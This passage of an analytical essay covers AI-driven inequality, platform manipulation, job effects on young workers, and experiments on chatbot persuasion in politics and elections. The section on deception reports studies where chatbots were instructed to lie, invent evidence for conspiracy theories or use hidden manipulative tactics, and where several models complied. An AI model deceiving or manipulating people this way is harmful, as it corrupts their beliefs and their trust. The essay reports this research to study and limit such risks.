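where k is the amount of capital per worker and c is a constant. If σ is below 1, more capital reduces the owners' share, and if σ is above 1, more capital increases it. Suppose owners start with 40% of income and capital per worker quadruples.

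| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Owners' share of income afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 57% |
| Unlimited | 73% |

Most evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States. The owners' share has stayed between about 20% and 40% in developed countries. These data count against Piketty's account of history, but they can't refute a prediction that AI will raise σ. Anyone who doubts that prediction has to argue that people will remain a bottleneck.

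If they don't, income inequality would rise towards the much higher inequality of ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Before redistribution, it is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for wealth, and it appears to be well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which play no part in automated production. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

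Unequal rates of return can concentrate wealth further. Suppose one family earns 10% a year, another earns 8%, and both reinvest everything. The ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's will grow about 2.5 times in 50 years. Large investors can often earn more because they can buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

The losses could be worst in poor countries. For the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of workers who became much more productive when firms imported equipment and know-how. If machines replace labour, this advantage disappears. Natural resources wouldn't make up for it, because income from them is only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries. People in Malawi could lose their route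 out of poverty, and they have no vote in the countries that could tax the owners.

### Whether taxes could share the gains

Trammell and Patel think redistribution would in some ways become easier if machines did all the work. Governments now hesitate to tax high earners heavily because they want people to work hard and start businesses, and that reason would disappear. Voters also tend to consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages.

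But investors can avoid a country's tax on capital by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts in two countries. If one raises its tax, she can put all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, she would have twice as much in the low-tax country after around a decade. At 100% a year, which might be possible if robots build more robots, this would take no more than a year. A successful tax haven could even outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, but they doubt that governments could agree on one.

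In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes the way they argue for two of their claims, that labour's share will fall to zero and that only a global capital tax could then contain inequality. He found it hard to keep track of the separate questions in the argument, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

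The answers to some of these questions change the numbers considerably. If owners receive 70 out of an output of 100 but spend 30 replacing worn-out machines, they keep 40 out of a net output of 70, or 57% rather than 70%. The labour share might also stay well above zero if people prefer musicians, priests and carers to be human. If owners always spent a tenth of their income on human services, labour would keep roughly a tenth of the total. By the earlier calculation, pay could then hold steady if output grew sixfold.

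Trammell and Patel added a qualification in January 2026. In a simple economy where capital alone drives growth, a government could tax all consumption at a flat rate and give everyone an equal payment without discouraging saving. This could keep everyone out of poverty, but it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming completely concentrated if large investors earned higher returns. A few families could then still hold most of the economy's power.

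How long this would last depends partly on the law. Heirs have often squandered family fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect rich families to prevent this with trusts, and perhaps with AI systems that can't change their instructions. That would bring the world close to the comfortable but permanent oligarchy that is hard to classify under Bostrom's definition. However, a trust lasts only as long as courts enforce it, and a legislature could still break it up, so the extreme inequality that compounding can produce would not necessarily be permanent.

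The outcome then depends on whether voters keep control of the legislature. Drago and Laine's intelligence curse is a reason to doubt that they will, but Trammell and Patel answer that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being necessary for production. They suggest that a society could deliberately maintain a balance of power that used to arise by itself, just as people go to the gym once work no longer keeps them fit. This is their least convincing suggestion, because a government that feared its citizens might release a virus would have a strong excuse to watch all of them.

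### Platforms that learn what fools people

Companies can also use data to manipulate users and profit at their expense. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar, *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2025) models a platform that repeatedly chooses which of several products to offer a user, who learns only slowly how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning that they have features that temporarily make them seem better than they are, so a bad product can pass for a good one.

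AI lets the platform learn from many other users which products are glossy, while the user has only her own experience. The manipulation also requires her to be somewhat naive, because if she realised that the platform favoured glossy products, she would distrust whatever it showed her.

Whether a user gains or loses from a platform's AI depends on how long a bad product's gloss lasts, meaning how long it seems better than it is. In a simplified example, a good product earns the platform $2 a month for a year, or $24, while a glossy bad one earns $5 a month until the user notices and stops buying. If she notices after 2 months, the bad product earns only $10, so the platform does better by using its data to find her a good one. If she notices after 10 months, the bad product earns $50, so the platform uses the same data to sell it to her. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise find in their full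 model that AI helps users when gloss is short-lived and harms them when it is long-lived.

In most economic models a larger selection helps buyers, but here it can make the harm worse because the platform does the selecting. If 5% of products are bad but have long-lasting gloss, a platform with 10 products has about a 40% chance of having at least one of them. With 100 products the chance is over 99%, and the platform will typically have about five. When the user sees through one, the platform can offer another.

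This result applies better to products whose faults take a long time to appear, such as investments, diets and perhaps AI companions, than to products like shoes, whose faults show quickly. Independent testing or honest reviews would shorten the time a bad product looks good, and a competing platform could attract users by treating them better. The model doesn't cover political beliefs, where a voter may never find out that a claim was false. Users in the model eventually learn, so it supports the claim that AI can repeatedly take money from people more than the claim that it can control them permanently.

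### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed recent evidence on jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month through June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

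They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. These young workers had 89 jobs in the exposed occupations for every 100 in 2022, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if employment there had grown as fast as in the less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

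Firms mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen, and it has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base salaries changed little, although the data exclude bonuses and shares. A graduate may therefore fail to get a first job as a software engineer even though engineers who already have jobs notice no change.

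The type of AI use seems to matter, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model would suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where AI mainly does the task from those where it mainly helps a person do it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. One possible explanation is that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, more easily than judgement from years of practice.

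This is a fairly ordinary distributional harm, serious for those affected but repairable. It could get worse if firms that don't train beginners later lack experienced workers and have to rely on AI for senior work too.

### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, and several of those differences could have affected young workers at the same time.

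Education is the most troublesome alternative explanation. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees reduces this difference to 9 points, and the result is only marginally significant. Education might be the true cause, or AI might be replacing the skills colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

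The trend also began before ChatGPT. Relative employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 are harder to explain that way, because relative employment was back near its 2018–2019 level by late 2022 and kept falling for more than three years.

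Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates when the first version of the study appeared. Rates began to rise in March 2022, only months before ChatGPT's release. But adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point gap essentially unchanged. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

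Remote work is another possible explanation, since managers may find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll records and still found a link, so the disagreement may come from the data.

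Other countries and surveys give a weaker picture:

- In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 2 points in 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.
- The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but disagree sharply on education, health and public administration.
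- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024.

The ADP sample contains few small firms, so some young people may have found work at start-ups that it doesn't cover. But the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain. Brookings' overview, *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, stresses that all this research is at an early stage.

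AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American office jobs, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. The 19% figure doesn't measure AI's effect on young people in general.

### Income shares and market power

AI's effect on the labour share is even harder to identify. The American labour share began a marked decline around 2000, long before generative AI, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions, earlier automation and the growth of a few very large companies. Any of these could also cause a further fall in the next few years. The evidence that AI was responsible would be stronger if the share fell first and furthest in firms that used AI to replace workers, and then fell in similar firms that adopted it later.

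Market concentration is easier to observe. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced AI, and a few companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, own much of the computing power. But if several AI companies compete and prices fall, most of the benefit can go to the firms and households that use their products, even though a handful of suppliers make nearly all the sales. A company's spending on chips and electricity may also exceed its revenue, even when that revenue is large.

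Concentrated computing power is more worrying than concentrated revenue, because a firm that controls scarce chips can decide who else gets to compete. But owning data centres doesn't give a company an army or votes, and governments have broken up or regulated dominant firms in oil, railways and telephones. Present market shares can show who is positioned to gain a lot from AI, but not whether a government will still be able to take back some of those gains in 2050.

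## Experiments on how well AI persuades people

Whether voters ever take back those gains depends partly on their beliefs, which AI may be able to change. Researchers can test this more directly than most claims about AI and power by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot and measuring how much their opinions change.

### How the experiments work

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, such as "The government should raise fuel tax", usually from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment or control group. The treatment group talks to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, while the control group typically chats about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

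Chance alone decides who talks to the persuasive chatbot, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. If the treatment group's average rises from 50 to 61 and the control group's from 50 to 51, the chatbot's effect is 10 percentage points (pp), because opinions would have risen by one point anyway.

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move. It also doesn't show how many people changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 30 on a 100-point agreement scale still disagrees. Figures from different studies are hard to compare because some researchers compare a chatbot with no persuasion, while others compare it with an advertisement or one-sided written material.

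### Facts persuade more than personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9.4 percentage points, or 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

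Talking to a model persuaded people more than reading a message it wrote. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. This may be because a chatbot can answer the particular doubts a person raises, but a conversation also gives it more time and more words.

The researchers tested eight strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's experiences and listens sympathetically. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion.

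Giving the model information about the listener increased its persuasive effect by only about 0.4 percentage points. The information included the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and party. This weakens the case for the common fear that AI will sway people mainly by tailoring messages to each person. Earlier results were less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, but clearly more persuasive when it had a little personal information about the other person. None of these experiments gave a model the kind of record that an AI companion could collect over years of private conversation, so the 0.4-point figure may not apply to AI companions.

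The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to use information and 78% when it had other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because persuasion didn't rise with their number once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make up evidence didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the model's share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

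The results have mixed implications for the concentration of power. If persuasion depended mainly on a model's size, only the richest companies and governments could afford the most persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power makes it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 percentage points.

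They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a listener most. Using it to pick replies raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 percentage points to 9, which matched an earlier version of GPT-4o. That would make persuasive AI harder for one company to monopolise or for a government to police. But in this case, the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to pick its replies.

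### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about a housing policy may be easier to change than a choice of president. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, the American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that had to stay respectful and factual while tailoring its arguments to their stated preferences.

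The website The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The shifts were about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a great deal about both candidates. A 3.9-point shift in how warmly people rate a candidate doesn't mean that 3.9% of them would vote differently.

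Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. They could be larger if people didn't suspect anything, or much smaller if people ignored the chatbot.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) directly compared chatbots with campaign advertising. One question was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Conversations with AI raised the share of people in favour by about 20 percentage points, while a 30–60 second campaign video raised it by about 14. On the minimum wage, the increases were 14 points for AI and 6 for the video, but the researchers had to adjust the video figure from an earlier study because a technical fault had left their video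 blank.

The chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, which take longer to read than the video took to watch, so some of the difference may come from the extra time. The difference would still matter to a campaign if people were willing to spend that time with a chatbot.

Chen and colleagues also reused the instruction from the *Science* experiments to supply facts and evidence, and found that it made no overall difference. It reduced the effect of one OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, from about 17 pp to 13 pp. Facts may therefore persuade less reliably than the British results suggest.

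### AI against champion debaters

A one-minute video is fairly easy to beat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong reasons to win, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The listeners didn't know whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to professionals. One group was the 87 best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The researchers also recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in the expert groups could win up to £1,000.

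| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

AI also got more people to switch sides. Among listeners who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. The researchers found no convincing evidence that any of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments did better than AI did in an average conversation.

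Forty-three of the debaters then had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 pp, which could easily be chance. The table understates how far AI's lead narrowed, because its last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the second experiment. Measured the same way, the lead was 6.0 pp before coaching.

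Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies made far more difference. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore made some AI systems wait about 92 seconds and write around 50 words. These systems' estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

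This suggests that the AI was more persuasive mainly because it supplied more material, without needing special insight into the listener's psychology. The chat interface probably also helped the AI, because the human persuaders couldn't paste prepared text or type while waiting for an answer. Real campaigns could use prepared answers, but they would have no reason to slow their AI down.

The number of claims makes persuasion hard to distinguish from manipulation. A listener who hears 37 claims in about 14 minutes gets a new one roughly every 23 seconds, too fast to check more than a few. The listeners were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A chatbot could therefore mislead people without using psychological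 tricks.

### Petitions and donations

Someone who wants to raise money or gather a crowd needs to change what people do as well as what they think. In the last of the four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave each listener a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. They compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

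The AI's gain was more than three times as large, though people didn't necessarily give three times as much in total, because the control group donated too. Giving up a few pence of a bonus is also a much smaller sacrifice than making a monthly payment from a bank account.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

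The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. Helping people plan how they would act raised signing by 21 points, and letting the AI combine all the methods raised it by 24 points.

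In the first experiment, the researchers found essentially no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing. But that estimate rests on only 15 combinations of model and instruction. By a standard approximation, it is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5 in either direction, so the two effects may still be related.

Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A political movement might therefore gain more from using AI to mobilise its supporters than to convert its opponents. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so these results are weak evidence of whether AI could get people to join a strike, let alone a coup.

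### Deception and manipulative tactics

The chatbots in these experiments mainly gave reasons, though some were false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) deliberately had AI mislead people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot allowed to lie then argued for or against the theory. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

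The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On average, this version raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The experiment measured belief before and after the conversation but had no control group, because earlier work had found almost no change when people talked about something else. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as the version without safeguards in both directions. One participant rated the idea that the government controls behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft at 49 before the conversation and at 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

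The AI was more persuasive in some ways when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, but only 7% did when it argued for one. In the fourth, participants wrote imaginary social media posts and said how likely they were to share them. Talking to an AI that opposed the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Talking to one that promoted it raised that share by at most about 9 percentage points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe privately.

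These findings bear on Kasirzadeh's idea that each deception makes the next one easier. In the first experiment, people whom the AI had misled became somewhat more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories it hadn't mentioned, and they trusted AI more than before. Both changes could make later deceptions easier, but the experiment followed each person through only one conversation, and the participants' reluctance to share would slow the spread from person to person.

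Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation more directly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They tested whether the company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, could influence people's views on a public policy or their choice between two investment funds or two food supplements.

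Some participants talked with a version of the model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Others talked with a version that had the same goal but no such instructions, and that had to avoid inventing information. A control group read one-sided cards. In the policy conversations, 30% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 9% of the second version's.

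The extra tactics made no detectable difference to people's views on policy. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and they did so about equally well. The results varied by subject, however:

- With investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a preference people already had.
- With supplements, it was better at getting people to switch sides, while the other version was actually worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

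Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't say which tactics worked in the two areas where the instructions seemed to matter. Even so, their results give little support to the idea that today's AI has unusually powerful psychological tricks. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, which is a reason for caution about generalising from British and American volunteers, the only participants in most of the other experiments.

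### Protections that researchers have tested

Telling an AI to be truthful can make it much less effective at promoting falsehoods. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than without the instruction, but lowered belief by about the same amount as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was assigned to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts.

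The remaining effect is harder to remove. The AI could still select true but suggestive facts and leave out the context, so that each sentence would pass a fact-check but together they would lead to a wrong conclusion. A rule against false statements therefore wouldn't prevent all manipulation.

Some developers have built in stronger protection than others. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all promoted conspiracy theories when the researchers asked them to, and raised belief by 16–23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a capable model can resist such instructions. But it also shows how much influence developers have, because they could use the same control to stop a model from arguing for a tax on AI companies.

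Corrections also worked well. After the first experiment, the people whom the AI had misled had a second conversation, which explained the deception and rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had become almost certain about the chemicals in aircraft trails ended at 10. These corrections came immediately, addressed the exact claims and reached everyone in the experiment. Outside a laboratory, a victim of deception may never hear a correction or may distrust whoever offers it.

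People can be warned about AI persuasion before anyone knows what the AI will say. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short notice that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced the AI's effect on political opinions by about 46%. Adding which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference.

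The finding is recent and hasn't been peer reviewed. The reduction was small in points, about 2 on a 100-point scale when the researchers pooled all the warnings, because opinions hadn't moved very far to begin with. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, but Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether it would also make people resist an AI correcting a false belief. It is also unclear whether people would keep paying attention to a warning they saw every day.

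Knowing that a chatbot is meant to persuade you is at best a partial defence. Voters in the election experiments knew this, and the chatbot still shifted their views. A manipulator also has no reason to warn people, so a law or the platform company would have to require a warning.

### How long the effects last

The effects fade, but not always completely. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the change in the American election experiment remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

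The longest follow-up comes from the contest with the debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 people answered. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, the AI and the canvassers no longer had any detectable effect on how much they donated. The researchers hadn't planned this follow-up in advance, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the main results.

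A single conversation thus leaves only a small trace after most of a year. People can talk to AI every day, however, and repeated conversations might keep an effect alive. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone by e points, and a fraction r of the total shift remains by the time of the next. Just after each conversation, the shift would eventually settle at

e / (1 − r)

If e is 10 and r is 0.4, close to the British figure for one month, the shift would settle at about 17 points after each conversation and fall to about 7 before the next. This calculation is only an illustration and assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first. Later conversations might work less well if people get bored or run out of doubts for the AI to answer, or better if people come to trust it more. None of these experiments tested which happens.

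In this calculation, the shift lasts only while the conversations continue. Controlling opinion permanently would therefore require permanent access to people and some way to stop them from leaving, which depends more on power than on how well AI argues.

### From one conversation to a whole population

The experiments also pay participants to talk to the AI, and many would presumably not have spent 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot otherwise. Outside the laboratory, an AI first has to get people's attention, and they may resent the attempt. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. In both countries, people found contact through AI less acceptable than contact through a human campaigner, and thought worse of the organisation responsible.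 Participants were reacting to a description, so people might feel differently about a chatbot they already used and liked.

In most of the conversations, people also heard only one side. In an election, someone who talks to one party's chatbot could talk to the other's an hour later, and the effects might largely cancel out. The corrections to the conspiracy conversations are the closest test of this, and there the second speaker won easily. But the second speaker could reveal that the first had lied, which ordinary rivals can rarely do. If both parties rented their chatbots from the same company, that company could favor one party by making the other's arguments slightly weaker.

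The choice of topics and participants may have made the effects larger than they would be for firmer beliefs. The first of the 2025 British experiments used policies with moderate support, chosen so that opinions had room to move, and the conspiracy experiments used theories that people were already unsure about. Persuading someone to raise her support for a housing policy from 45 to 55 is very different from persuading her to accept a government she can never remove.

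However, the experiments leave out conditions that could make AI more influential. The AI was unfamiliar to participants, whereas Barnes's more plausible case was a companion that someone had known for months. It usually discussed one subject, while a widely used assistant could influence what a person hears about hundreds. Participants could also return to their usual newspapers and friends afterwards, which people under an authoritarian government might not be able to do.

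A randomised experiment probably couldn't test lasting control over a population, even with far more money. Researchers would have to cut people off from other sources of information for years and leave false beliefs uncorrected, which no ethics committee should allow. Akbulut and colleagues say they can't justify causing real harm in an experiment, and they made every participant pass a quiz on the debriefing.

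## Manipulation observed outside the laboratory

Campaigns, governments and fraudsters have been free to try AI persuasion since ChatGPT appeared, with no ethics committee supervising them. If AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments, someone should have changed a lot of minds with it by now. Elections are the obvious place to look, because campaigns spend enormous sums trying to change votes and officials count the votes.

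### The elections of 2024

Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and some commentators predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence afterwards and concluded that AI had much less influence on national elections than people had feared. Older influences mattered far more, including politicians' willingness to lie. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also found no significant evidence that AI had altered results.

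People have tried to use AI to manipulate voters. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received an automated call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Donald Trump shared an AI-made image of the singer Taylor Swift endorsing him. Swift corrected this on social media, where she has a far larger audience than most victims of fakes.

Simon and Altay expect small effects for several reasons, chiefly that mass persuasion is hard whatever tool a campaign uses. Voters already have a party, a social identity and material interests, which usually matter more to them than the latest message. They also choose whom to trust, and a campaign has to compete for their attention with everything else on their phones. Tailoring messages with AI seems to add little, as the laboratory experiments also found.

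Large field experiments test political persuasion by changing what real voters receive and measuring how they respond. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 experiments on American campaign contact and advertising, then ran nine of their own. In both sets, the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Another team removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or feelings about the candidates. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters changed turnout only slightly.

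Human persuasion evidently has much less effect outside the laboratory. The professional canvassers in the 2026 experiments were less persuasive than AI but still moved opinions by about 7 points, while campaign contact in general elections has on average had roughly no effect on votes. The comparison isn't exact, because an opinion about one policy is easier to change than a vote. But AI could be twice as persuasive as a canvasser and still change very few votes.

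This case is a weaker guide to the future. Most of the experiments that Simon and Altay cite tested older methods, such as advertisements and personal visits, rather than long conversations with a chatbot. Simon and Altay also limit their argument to broadly democratic countries, where a voter who hears a lie from one side can usually hear the other side's answer. A government that controls the media could use AI very differently. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn that the relative calm of 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

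### The problem of reaching people

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that the latest models can beat experienced campaigners in experiments, but he thinks arguing well is easier than getting someone's attention and then shifting a view they already hold. He expects these two bottlenecks to limit AI for the foreseeable future.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) adds that participants in experiments have already agreed to listen and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source by default. A real canvasser first has to get people to listen.

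A simple calculation shows how much depends on reach. Suppose 10 million people vote in a contest between two candidates, and one candidate offers voters a chatbot. If a fraction r of voters talk to it and a fraction s of those switch to its candidate, the margin between the candidates changes by

2 × r × s

because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. The table assumes that 3% of the people who talk to the chatbot switch.

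| Share of voters who talk to the chatbot | Number who talk to it | Votes that switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200,000 | 6,000 | 0.12 points |
| 15% | 1.5 million | 45,000 | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 5 million | 150,000 | 3 points |

The 3% assumption is reasonable for the United States but may be low for other countries. David Rand, a senior author on the election experiments, told AFP that about one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention, as did roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland. At the one-in-ten rate, the margin would move by 0.4 points if 2% of voters talked to the chatbot and by 10 points if half did.

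Several things would reduce these figures. Rand points out in AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes. The effect also fades within weeks, so a conversation in early October would matter much less than one on the day before the election. An opponent using a chatbot would offset some of the remaining effect.

Even 6,000 votes can decide a close race. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by an official margin of 537 votes. But almost anything can change the result of an election that close, so AI's ability to do so doesn't give anyone dependable control over who wins.

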